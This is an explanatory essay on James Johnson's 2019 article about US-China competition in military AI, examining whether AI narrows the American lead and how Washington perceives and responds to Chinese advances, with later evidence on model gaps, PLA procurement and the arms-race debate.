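# James Johnson's "The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?"

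## The article, its terms and its argument in outline

*The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?* (2019) is a journal article by strategic studies scholar James Johnson about the rivalry between the United States and China in military artificial intelligence (AI). Johnson argues that competition over AI and related technologies will probably narrow the technological gap between the two countries, and that officials in Washington will treat even small Chinese advances as threats to national security. He connects both claims to the old question in international relations of how many leading powers the world has.

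Johnson published the article online in The Pacific Review in October 2019, with the subtitle "Washington's strategic responses to Chinese AI-enabled military technology". It later appeared in print in volume 34, issue 3, pages 351–378. His 2020 article in The Washington Quarterly is a separate work on AI and nuclear weapons.

Johnson was writing fairly early in the scholarly study of AI and national security. A year before, Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, had remarked that the popular press and trade journals were full of AI, while scholars had done less systematic work on what it meant for national security. Horowitz covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a deliberately limited task, such as IBM's Watson playing the quiz show Jeopardy or AlphaGo playing Go. Johnson also covers "AI-enabling technologies", those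 on which AI systems depend or with which engineers combine them, such as microchips, 5G mobile networks, robotics, quantum computing and the analysis of very large datasets. This makes his argument harder to test than it first looks, because a country can lead in 5G and trail in chips, so "the gap" cannot be measured as a single quantity.

### Later versions

Johnson returned to the subject at least twice. Chapter 3 of his book *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) is titled "New challenges to military-techno Pax Americana". The book as a whole is about how weapons that incorporate AI might upset the stability between nuclear-armed states. He then reworked the argument for a single region in a chapter of a Routledge volume, *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies* (2022).

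The 2022 chapter repeats some sentences from the 2019 article almost word for word. It names South Korea, Singapore and Japan as the smaller advanced states that stand to gain from AI, which the article's introduction leaves unnamed. More importantly, in the chapter Johnson answers some questions that he only raises in the article's abstract and introduction. Several steps in the argument therefore rest on the 2022 text, and he may not have held them in the same form in 2019.

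### Four terms

Pax Americana, Latin for "American peace", is named on the model of the Roman and British versions. It is most safely defined as the international order that the United States has led since 1945 and has sustained in part by military power. The encyclopedia entry *Pax Americana* also dates it from 1945, but makes unipolarity, the organization of the world around a single centre of power, its defining feature. That fits the years after the Soviet collapse better than the Cold War, when there were two such centres. According to E-International Relations' *American Military Power and World Peace*, the United States has nearly 750 base facilities in more than 80 countries, and its 2023 defence budget was larger than those of the next ten countries combined. Johnson's "military-techno" refers to one support of that order, the possession of better military technology than anyone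 else.

Polarity is the number of leading powers in the international system: one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or several (multipolar). The Cold War system, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, was bipolar. Johnson defines polarity more loosely, as "the nature and distribution of power within the international system", which leaves open what a state must have to count as a pole. Scholars have not settled this either. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* describes a continuing dispute over whether today's system has one pole, two or several, and notes that some scholars would drop the concept as too narrow to be useful.

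Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A 5G network that carries video to phones, for example, can also link sensors, drones and commanders. In the 2022 chapter, Johnson quotes a Chinese telecommunications researcher who expects such networks to produce so much battlefield data that armies will need AI to analyse it, and even to issue commands.

A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit a state gains by developing or fielding a technology before its rivals. For example, the United States first used stealth aircraft in combat in 1989, and no rival had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20 in 2017. A technology that rivals can copy in a year or two gives little lasting benefit. Johnson added in 2022 that capturing or keeping the advantage in AI will depend on the doctrine and strategy that armed forces develop for using it.

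### The questions and the argument

Johnson asks three questions in his abstract. Will the rivalry between the United States and China come to dominate world politics, making the world bipolar rather than multipolar? Why do Americans regard Chinese progress in dual-use AI as a danger to their first-mover advantage? What might the United States do about it? In the introduction he also asks, more broadly, what military innovation in the two countries means for the strategic balance between them.

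Two of the three questions in the abstract are about American beliefs and policy, as is the subtitle. None of the three questions is about how good Chinese military AI actually is.

Johnson does not number the steps of his argument, so the sequence below is a reconstruction from the 2019 abstract and introduction and the 2022 chapter. Another reader might well divide it differently.

1. The order that the United States leads rests partly on a lead in military technology. Johnson takes this for granted in the title of 2019, and he writes in the abstract of American "technological hegemony", hegemony being one state's dominance over the others, here in a single field. The connection between the lead and the order is plainest in a document he quotes in 2022, the Pentagon's first AI strategy. There the Pentagon maintained that the country must adopt military AI to keep its strategic position,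 prevail on future battlefields and safeguard the existing order.

2. AI narrows that lead. In 2019 Johnson expects competition over dual-use AI and its enabling technologies to shrink the gap between the great military powers, notably the United States and China, and to a lesser extent the gap that separates other technically advanced states. He spells out the cause in 2022: civilian demand and commercial money drive these technologies, so smaller states can take them up more easily than they could the products of purely military research.

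3. Washington reads even incremental Chinese progress as a threat. Johnson states this outright in 2019, as a prediction: American officials will probably look at Chinese advances "through a military lens" and treat any progress at all as a matter of national security. In the conclusion of the 2022 chapter he ties the reaction to something larger, China's approach to parity.

4. The American responses deepen the rivalry. How Washington might respond is one of the questions of 2019. In 2022 Johnson writes that measures such as the restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, could speed up the severing of ties between the two countries and feed a security dilemma, a situation in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe and provoke countermeasures.

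5. The distribution of power shifts, towards two poles first and perhaps several later. This too is a question in 2019. In 2022 Johnson judges a Sino-American bipolar order more likely "in the short-to-medium term", and expects the spread of commercial technology to raise the standing of countries such as South Korea, Singapore and Australia over time.

Johnson's argument looks more like two arguments with the same conclusion. The first, about capabilities, is that AI is narrowing the United States' lead and so changing the distribution of power among states. The second, about perceptions, is that American officials see Chinese progress as a threat and act on that belief, which worsens relations. Either could be right without the other. If the United States kept its lead for another thirty years, its officials could still be alarmed and impose restrictions, and the security dilemma would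 operate just as Johnson describes. The lead could also shrink without anybody in Washington much noticing.

The argument from perceptions cannot establish a change in polarity on its own. Whether a state is a pole depends on what it can do, and fear in Washington does not by itself make China stronger. Fear can produce a contest that looks bipolar, with two camps and neighbours under pressure to pick one, while the underlying distribution of power stays the same. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that the measures Washington takes out of alarm change what the two countries can build and field. This may be true, since the measures might slow China down or push it to develop its own substitutes faster. But Johnson offers little support for this premise in the 2022 chapter, where the American measures lead to mistrust and a greater risk of conflict, and he derives the change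 in polarity mainly from the technology.

### Capability, perception and the question mark

Johnson makes some claims in his own voice and attributes others to Americans. He himself claims that the gap is narrowing. He mostly reports the threat to American primacy as other people's view, and in the 2019 abstract and introduction he nearly always calls it a "perceived" challenge or a "perceived" threat. He also makes his own prediction about how Washington will treat incremental progress, but this is a prediction about behaviour, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the officials are right about China.

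Johnson does not always separate his own view from the American perceptions he describes. In the 2019 introduction he says that he is building on a literature that "reinforces the perception" in the United States that Chinese AI will threaten America's "unassailable first-mover advantage". An unassailable advantage is not under threat. If the adjective is Johnson's, he is telling readers that the Americans are mistaken; if it is the Americans', their beliefs are inconsistent. He probably means only that nobody had yet matched the United States. His example of the literature is Allen and Chan's 2017 study of AI and national security for Harvard's Belfer Center. If such work reinforces the perception, an article that builds on it may well do the same.

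Parts of the 2022 chapter suggest that Johnson believes there is an AI arms race, while others suggest only that he thinks Americans believe there is one. He writes that Chinese progress will feed a perception of Beijing's intentions that may be "accurate or otherwise", and that even the perception of a lost advantage could have severe consequences for security. He also warns, following the researcher Heather Roff, that fast competition is not necessarily an arms race and that calling it one makes a real one more likely. A few pages later, however, he refers to "the global AI arms race" as a fact.

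In the 2019 title, Johnson asks whether the technological part of the Pax Americana is ending, and the question mark should be taken seriously. His 2022 references include an earlier article by the political scientist Christopher Layne, "This Time It's Real: The End of Unipolarity and the Pax Americana" (2012), whose title has no such reservation. In Johnson's 2021 book, the chapter title has "new challenges" in place of "end". In 2022 he still calls it "an open question" whether American strengths in research spending, innovation and cyber operations would be enough to forestall a shift in the military balance if China caught up in AI. He is less cautious near the end of the same chapter, where he describes American credibility, legitimacy and ability to impose its will as "fast eroding", without qualification. On the whole, though, his position is that the American lead is under pressure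 and may or may not survive.

### Reviews and criticism

Reviewers of Johnson's 2021 book have mostly written about its other subjects. The publisher's page for the book quotes several of them. Augusto Dall'Agnol, in the Journal of Strategic Studies, praised its explanation of the technology for readers without a technical background, and Reuben Steff, in Defense & Security Analysis, recommended it as a contribution to the study of strategic warfare and great power competition. Mark Grzegorzewski, in Intelligence and National Security, came closest to the subject of the 2019 article. He found the book new in its attention to how AI affects the gathering and analysis of intelligence, and through it what a state perceives and does. His praise relates to the half of the article's argument that deals with perception, although the mechanism is different. In the article, Americans misjudge or overreact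 to Chinese AI, whereas Grzegorzewski has in mind AI that shapes a government's picture of the world. Publishers pick such lines to sell books, and none of these addresses whether the American lead is shrinking.

Reinhold and Reuter (2022), reviewing *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Warfare*, stress Johnson's effort to separate proven capabilities from speculation. By their account, he thinks hype has made it easy to overstate both the opportunities and the dangers of military AI. This view is consistent with the claim that Washington reads too much into small Chinese advances. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI will redistribute power among states, because the more AI's military promise is exaggerated, the less power it will shift.

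The 2019 article does not seem to have drawn a published reply. The relevant criticisms address claims it shares with many other works, and one of them slightly predates it. In *Have Strategists Drunk the "AI Race" Kool-Aid?* (June 2019), Rogers observed that officials and analysts had come to treat a Sino-American race for dominance in AI as almost an axiom, and questioned whether they should. This objection applies to Johnson wherever he speaks of the arms race in his own voice, and much less where he describes what Washington believes.

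The other criticism concerns first-mover advantage and comes from a recent volume edited by Hal Brands on stability in an age of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). Brands holds that American advantage is the foundation of stability. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes in its discussion of the volume that one of the contributors, Mark Leonard, disagrees. He predicts that AI will become a commodity and that any first-mover advantage will then disappear. This goes further than Johnson, who describes an American advantage that China may take away or reduce, and who in 2022 still writes of states "sustaining or capturing" such advantages in AI. If Leonard is right, neither country can gain a lasting first-mover advantage.

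## Does AI narrow the American military lead?

Johnson's claim that AI is shrinking the gap between the United States and China could mean any of three things. Chinese AI models may be getting closer in quality to American ones. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) may be putting AI into working military systems as fast as the American military does. Or Chinese forces may stand a better chance in a war against American forces than they used to. A country can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others, since an army can have an excellent model but never build it into a system, or build it into one that its soldiers use badly. As of late 2026, there is good evidence on models, some on military systems, and very little on combat.

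### Why China might catch up

Johnson's main reason is the commercial demand for AI. Firms in many countries make money by developing it and copying one another, and those countries' armed forces can use what the firms learn. Horowitz gives railways as a precedent. They moved armies in the nineteenth century, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks spread round the world and no state kept a lasting advantage. He adds that training an algorithm takes far more computing power than running it, so a country can use AI that it could not have trained. In 2018 his example of openness was TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI. As of 2026, some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose learned parameters are free to copy, so anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leading ones.

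The Chinese state can also pick a technology and push firms, universities and the armed forces towards it together. To show the scale of the effort, Johnson wrote in his 2022 chapter that China's 2017 AI plan aimed at more than $150 billion in government investment by 2030. This seems to be a mistake, because the plan's target of one trillion yuan, about $150 billion, was for the output of China's core AI industry, not for public spending. Reaching it would be little evidence of how much China spends on its military. Johnson also reports the criticism that state funding in China is wasteful and encourages overinvestment in whatever Beijing favours.

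"Direction" may be too simple a word for the relationship between the state and the firms. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, began as a hedge fund's side project and at first avoided state money. According to War on the Rocks, it has since entered advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion from investors led by a state-backed fund, mostly because it is short of computing power. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are working on everything from chips to applications, and that they aim to put AI to use rather than reach artificial general intelligence.

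China's data is supposed to be an advantage because AI systems learn from examples, and China has a great many people online and few barriers to collecting data on what they do there. Johnson cites an industry forecast that China would hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020 and could hold over 30 percent by 2030. The forecast matters less than it seemed to, because language models learn largely from public text, which American and Chinese firms can both collect. Johnson doubts that China's commercial data will transfer easily to military uses, and payment records, for example, will not train a system to recognize a radar. China may well be behind in military data. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul point out in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as classified images of weapons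 and the electromagnetic signatures of radars.

Civil-military fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and data between its civilian economy and its armed forces. The PLA advertises a requirement, and a civilian firm adapts a similar product it already sells, encouraged by subsidies and tax incentives. The policy makes up for the difficulty China's large defence companies have historically had in developing this kind of technology. The United States has also had difficulties working with civilian technology firms. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after its employees protested, and in early 2026 the American government declared Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a supply chain risk.

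Finally, Johnson writes that China can acquire foreign technology through industrial espionage, by pressuring foreign partners in joint ventures to hand it over, and by investing in American start-ups. In 2017, he writes, the state-run firm Haiyin Capital beat the US Air Force to AI software made by the American company Neurala. He thinks espionage "can, however, only take the Chinese so far", and gives more weight to the growth of China's own research base.

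### From holiday photos to targets

Johnson identifies three constraints that work against these forces. The first is hardware, which includes both the processors and the work of making software and equipment function together correctly. The second is the complexity of machine learning, and the third is the money and expertise needed to deploy it, which many armed forces lack. He uses these constraints to explain why AI will be slow to reach smaller powers, and expects them to keep the United States and China in the lead. But they also apply to larger states, including China.

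Horowitz observes that the image recognition software that tags holiday photos and the software in Project Maven do the same basic job of identifying things in pictures quickly. Suppose a Chinese company has an excellent model for ordinary photographs, and the PLA wants to use it to find missile launchers in drone video.

The model has learned from clear pictures taken at street level, but it now has to work from above, through haze, on vehicles whose crews have hidden them. There are few labelled pictures of the launchers it must find. In the company's data centre it had as much power and bandwidth as it needed, but on a drone it has a small processor and a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. Errors also matter more. If the drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and the model classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag about 20 launchers and about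 100 other vehicles, so five out of six alarms will be false. That error rate would be acceptable in a photo app but not for an artillery battery, so somebody has to check the alarms, and the army has to decide who that is, how long they get and what they may order. The enemy will also build decoys to fool the model.

The company's skill still helps a lot, since without it the PLA would have to start from nothing. But most of the remaining work is military, and a lead in consumer software does not shorten it much. Analysing drone video is also one of the easier cases. Horowitz notes that it threatens no officer's career and barely changes how a force fights. An algorithm that coordinates a whole battle would change who commands what, and may have no civilian counterpart to start from.

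### How quickly does military technology spread?

Horowitz, whom Johnson cites, is more careful about how fast commercial technology spreads. He calls AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon, and argues that its effect on the balance of power depends on who can adopt it. Adopting it takes money and organizational change. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but treated it as a way to spot for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it instead as a floating airfield.

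Horowitz then describes two possible futures. If military uses of AI stay close to civilian ones, they will spread fast, first-mover advantages will be hard to keep, and the gap between the United States and China will narrow, as will many others. If the important uses come from purely military research, they will be hard to copy and the leaders will keep their advantages. Johnson's argument sounds like the first future. But which future arrives matters less to the contest between Washington and Beijing than one might expect, because Horowitz counts China among the leaders in the second future too. He allows that the PLA could shift power in Asia if it were quicker to develop battle-management algorithms or more willing to use them. In both futures, the danger for the United States is that a rival will make better use of American inventions.

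Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), are much more sceptical that rivals can copy advanced weapons. They argue that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that a rival can no longer learn how to build one by seeing, buying or even stealing a design. Much of the knowledge comes from the experience of engineers and organizations and is not in the blueprints. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships fairly quickly. China had far better access to foreign technology, including through cyber espionage, but struggled to match the performance of the American F-22 stealth fighter.

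How far this applies to AI depends on the part of the system. An open-weight model is about the worst case for their theory, since a downloaded copy is exactly as good as the original. The drone that carries it, with its engine, sensors and protected radio, is the sort of thing they were writing about. So even if models spread in weeks, the weapons that contain them may still spread slowly.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, reply directly to Horowitz by taking up the comparison with electricity and asking how electricity affected armed forces. They describe electricity as a "general-purpose technology", which keeps improving, has a very wide range of uses, and pays off fully only when other technologies change to suit it. They argue that such technologies affect armies through many small improvements and through the productivity of the whole economy, and that the largest effects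 take decades. In their view, buying one dynamo does not count as adopting electricity. Industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but American factories saw the full gain in productivity only in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned them.

They also expect the benefits to go to countries with a broad civilian industry in the technology. Their evidence is a comparison between Britain and Russia. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and at Tannenberg in 1914 its army was so short of signalling equipment and trained operators that the Germans could learn its marching orders. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, so general backwardness is a less convincing explanation for its failure with electrical technology.

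Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. I would not put much weight on the date, which comes from a single case, and they acknowledge that the wait may have shortened for more recent technologies. An army can also update software without rebuilding a factory. Their point about industry is stronger, but it doesn't clearly favour the United States. They think a wide base of AI engineers matters more than a handful of star researchers, and China in 2026 has a large AI industry of its own. The theory is a good reason to doubt that China will leap ahead, but a weaker reason to think it will stay behind.

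### Models and computing power

Johnson's prediction has held up well for AI models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points, compared with 368 for the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

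The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which makes the gap 52 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind.

China is further behind by other measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the longer estimate deserves some weight.

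These comparisons are between open and closed models, so they measure China against the United States only imperfectly. They leave out Chinese models whose weights are private and, as Raschka acknowledges, models that American laboratories have built but not released. Still, in its December 2025 report on China's military, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon also stated that Chinese progress during 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models.

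The United States is much further ahead in computing power. An essay in Foreign Affairs estimates that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Computing power limits how large a model a firm can train, how many experiments it can run, and how many users it can serve at once. DeepSeek's search for state-backed investors suggests that the Chinese shortage, which American export controls aggravate, is real. But a sevenfold advantage in computing power has so far produced a lead of only months in published models. Either Chinese developers use their chips very efficiently, or some of the American investment is reaching them by another route.

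That other route may be distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model and many questions, not a break-in. American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. If they are right, part of the Chinese advance depends on access that the Americans could cut off.

The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) argues against this in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro restored the honour of Chinese models?"). After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, there was a lull in Chinese releases, which many people took as proof. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and was better than its predecessor. Moonshot also attributes the earlier K3's strength to its own design innovations.

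This is fair evidence that distillation is not the full explanation. It does not rule out some distillation, since a developer could have gathered the answers before the defences were in place, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in the matter. In any case, a developer that relies on a stronger model's answers needs someone else to build that model first, so distillation can bring China close to the American frontier much more easily than it can take China past it.

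Chinese military researchers may not need to copy American models because they can use them directly. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that some had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes.

This helps make sense of Johnson's odd phrase about an "unassailable" first-mover advantage that China threatens. A country can keep its lead even if rivals quickly match each of its advances. Moonshot took about two months to match a Claude model, and by early December Anthropic had a better one on the market. Being first to a given level of quality brought the American firm little lasting benefit, but it was still ahead. It stays ahead because it can keep producing better models, which depends heavily on computing power. This is an advantage in resources, and a firm that had started second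 with the same resources would have it too. The American position may therefore be hard to assail even though American first-mover advantages, in the strict sense, are short-lived. Johnson does not distinguish between advantages in resources and advantages from moving first, and his argument would be clearer if he did.

### What the PLA is buying and using

The PLA describes its modernization in three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization links them through data networks. "Intelligentization" means building AI into weapons, command and planning. The aim is to find and strike the critical points of an enemy's military system, such as its command centres, sensors and communications, faster than the enemy can respond.

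The PLA's requests to suppliers are the best public evidence of what this means in practice. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and studied those on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA wanted help detecting American ships and submarines, predicting political unrest from news and social media, and making deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others specified advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

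Most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. None was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues note that the documents do not show whether anything worked or whether the PLA adopted it. The documents therefore support the view that the PLA is experimenting widely, but they don't show that it has caught up in the systems its units use.

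Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, judged that the Chinese military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and is probably using them for intelligence work. In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives reported that it uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models in cyber training exercises, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). These are mostly office and training uses, which need the least adaptation because the models run on ordinary servers and don't have to be fitted into aircraft.

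The three-month lag in models that Raschka measured is about as long as the PLA's fastest suppliers have to deliver a prototype. If building, testing and issuing a system takes years, it hardly matters whether the model inside was three months behind when the work began. How quickly each side turns prototypes into equipment matters far more, and Probasco and colleagues warn that America's better models do not guarantee that its military will deploy AI better. Cyber operations may be an exception, because the software is itself the weapon and a few months' lead in models could matter.

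Several of the Chinese requests resemble existing American programmes, including the Pentagon's plan to buy thousands of cheap drones and its project to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. This suggests that the PLA is following the United States in these areas, perhaps closely. According to the essay in Foreign Affairs, the American military has advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but rapid Chinese experimentation is likely to keep the gap narrow.

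### Would the PLA fight better?

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so nobody has seen it use AI against a capable enemy. Much of what would decide such a war has little to do with AI. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) assess the PLA's readiness for battle by examining how its services work together and how each would perform at sea, in the air and on land. The title is a Chinese expression for the effect of a long peace on an army.

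China's leaders seem to hope that AI will make up for some of this. They do not fully trust their officers' judgement, so the PLA has made many requests for software that advises commanders. If the software works, AI could do more for the PLA than for the American military, whose officers have more experience, and the gap in combat effectiveness would narrow even if the gap in technology did not. But inexperienced officers are also the least likely to notice when the software is wrong, and an enemy will feed it false information. Bresnick adds, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, that the PLA's centralized decision-making may keep it from benefiting much from such advice, and that it may not have enough technically skilled people.

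## How Washington reads and answers Chinese progress

Johnson argues that American officials treat even small Chinese advances as threats, and that their countermeasures make the rivalry worse. Because this argument is about perceptions, American policy since 2019 is a fair test of it whether or not China has caught up.

### The military lens

In 2019 Johnson based his prediction on the American belief that China threatens a first-mover advantage. His 2022 chapter gives the background, much of which concerns civil-military fusion. If civilian firms pass technology to the PLA, outsiders cannot easily tell a harmless advance from a dangerous one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* gives the example of China's joint laboratories, where engineers might test a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving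 tank the next. Observers who accept this account have little reason to regard even improvements to the car as purely commercial.

China's 2017 AI plan gave American officials further grounds for concern about Chinese military use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a "strategic technology" in the plan and set the goal of reaching world-leading levels by 2030. Most of the plan is about the economy, but the State Council also wanted AI to support military command and made civil-military integration one of six key tasks.

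American analysts often compare such developments to Sputnik. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead in missiles too. Within a year Washington had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Johnson describes AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go champion as China's "Sputnik moment", and reports that several American defence analysts saw one for the United States in the pace of AI and related technologies. In late 2024 a contributor to The Hill applied the phrase to a new reasoning model from DeepSeek.

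The Sputnik comparison suits China's case better than the American one. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik before the United States had put up a satellite, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was about four months behind the leading American models when it came out in January 2025. Talk of Sputnik was therefore a strong reaction to a modest advance, much as Johnson had predicted. But even a small advance is worrying if it shows how little Washington knew about a Chinese laboratory, and Amy Zegart, interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, stressed that DeepSeek took the American government by surprise.

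Johnson quotes policymakers as well as commentators. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, warned at a hearing that losing leadership in AI to China, Russia and others could have "grave implications for national security". Spending and restrictions are better evidence of what Washington believed, because a politician can give such a warning without having to act on it, and Cruz was not reacting to any particular Chinese advance.

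### Building up and holding back

Some of the American measures Johnson describes strengthen the United States' own forces, and others slow China down. The first group includes Project Maven, DARPA's AI Next research campaign, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (founded in 2018 to spread the use of AI across the armed services) and the Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy. Johnson presents all of them as responses to alarm about rivals, notably China and Russia. The strategy fits that description, since the Pentagon named Chinese and Russian investment in AI as a threat to American advantages. Maven fits it less well, because the Pentagon set it up in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan, and first used it on video from the war against Islamic State.

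The first measures to hold China back concerned investment. The Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley proposed closer scrutiny of Chinese investment in American technology companies, and in 2018 Congress widened the government's powers to screen foreign investment. In 2019 the Commerce Department required American firms to obtain a licence before selling to Huawei. Johnson calls the tightening restrictions on Huawei and on China's young chip makers "draconian".

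Haiyin Capital's investment in Neurala looks less like a Chinese triumph in Johnson's source, a New York Times report by Paul Mozur and Jane Perlez. Neurala had worked with the Air Force, and it turned to Haiyin after looking for funding and getting little response from the American military. Washington could block similar investments in the future, but the start-ups would still need money.

Johnson identifies several obstacles to the American response. Pentagon procurement is much slower than commercial innovation. If an armed service describes what it needs this year, receives the money in two years and signs a contract a year after that, the software it described will already be several generations old. Johnson also reports that long-term research gets too little money, that offices do not work together, and that top scientists are hard to attract and keep. The 2019 strategy contained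 few details about funding or implementation. He took Google's withdrawal from Maven as a sign that strained relations between the Trump administration and Silicon Valley would cause more trouble.

Johnson lists further measures that American analysts and policymakers had proposed. They wanted the Pentagon to run war games on disruptive uses of AI, and the government to have academics, engineers and think tanks work out a strategy for those uses. Military research should give priority to cheap autonomous systems and robots that let a small force do more, and to the weaknesses of such systems. Research agencies should get more money and support university programmes to preserve the American advantage in talent. They also proposed more research on reliable and "fail-safe" military AI, meaning systems that do little harm when they go wrong. For example, a drone that loses contact with its operator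 might fly home instead of continuing its attack.

None of these proposals would directly hold China back. The proposal for fail-safe AI also relates to Johnson's argument about perceptions. He thinks a measured American pace might produce better tools in the long run, but that the priority on safety could come under "intense pressure" if Chinese progress looked like an imminent threat. Alarm could then worsen relations and also make American weapons less reliable.

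### One action and one reaction

The Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy is the clearest example of the security dilemma. Twice during the Cold War, the United States used better technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision-guided ones. In late 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a third attempt, in which AI came to play a central part. American officials saw this as defensive, because China and Russia were eroding a technological lead that had helped deter them.

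Chinese strategists saw the US strategy as an attempt to widen the American lead. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, covers 140 Chinese articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, published between 1988 and 2022 and almost all from 2015 or later. One contributor, from a state-owned electronics company, wrote that the United States had released the strategy to pull further ahead and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University shared the American worry about first-mover advantage, arguing that a country that fell behind in AI might never recover because a war might not leave it time.

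Many Chinese strategists took AlphaGo's victory and two White House reports on AI in 2016 as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China published its own plan in July 2017, and foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American documents. Washington saw the Chinese plan as a bid for dominance, and the Pentagon then created an AI centre and strategy, so each government could believe it was responding to the other.

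The Chinese articles treat the United States as a benchmark, a model to copy and a source of anxiety. Ninety of the 140 mention it, and its name appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Most also present catching up as the goal, while many Americans at the time were warning that China was winning. This partly supports Johnson's suspicion that Washington's perceptions may be inaccurate, but the articles are public and do not state official policy. Many of their writers are military officers or defence engineers, who have the same reason as their American counterparts to stress that their country is behind. The Chinese government's 2017 plan set a higher goal than catching up, and the government had begun some AI initiatives before 2016. Even without the Third Offset, China would probably have invested heavily in AI for economic reasons.

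Johnson's use of the security dilemma is also open to question because the concept describes states that mainly want to be safe. If China instead wants to overturn the existing order in Asia, as the American officials he describes believe, their alarm is justified and American restraint might not ease tensions. Johnson never settles which of these aims he thinks China has.

The second difficulty is that Washington denies Huawei components in order to weaken the Chinese company, as Beijing correctly believes. Such restrictions can provoke countermeasures, such as spending on Chinese substitutes, but misunderstanding plays little part in that response. By contrast, any fear the Pentagon causes in Beijing by improving its own forces is a side effect, which better communication might reduce.

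### Is it an arms race?

Johnson warns against the term "arms race" but then uses it himself. General Jack Shanahan, who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more consistent, calling the rivalry "strategic competition, not an arms race" in a remark that Johnson quotes. He added that he did not want a future in which China had a fully AI-enabled force and the United States did not. That concern would also fit an arms race, so the distinction may matter more for public debate than for the Pentagon's plans.

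Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), go further and want to drop the term. They summarize a longer study, written with Daniel Lambach, of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The researchers looked at whether each paper presents one side's gain as necessarily another's loss, who takes part, what motivates them, and how the paper portrays AI.

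Schmid and colleagues found that the governments alternate between seeking an advantage over rivals and expecting gains from cooperation. The governments describe networks of companies, universities and ministries more than states acting alone, and they discuss security together with prosperity and status. AI appears only occasionally as a weapon, as in a Chinese passage about "killer bees". The researchers therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". They worry that talk of an arms race encourages governments to put speed before safety and leaves little hope for arms control. They cite Johnson's 2019 article for the point that politicians may use such talk to preserve their country's leadership or draw attention to its shortcomings.

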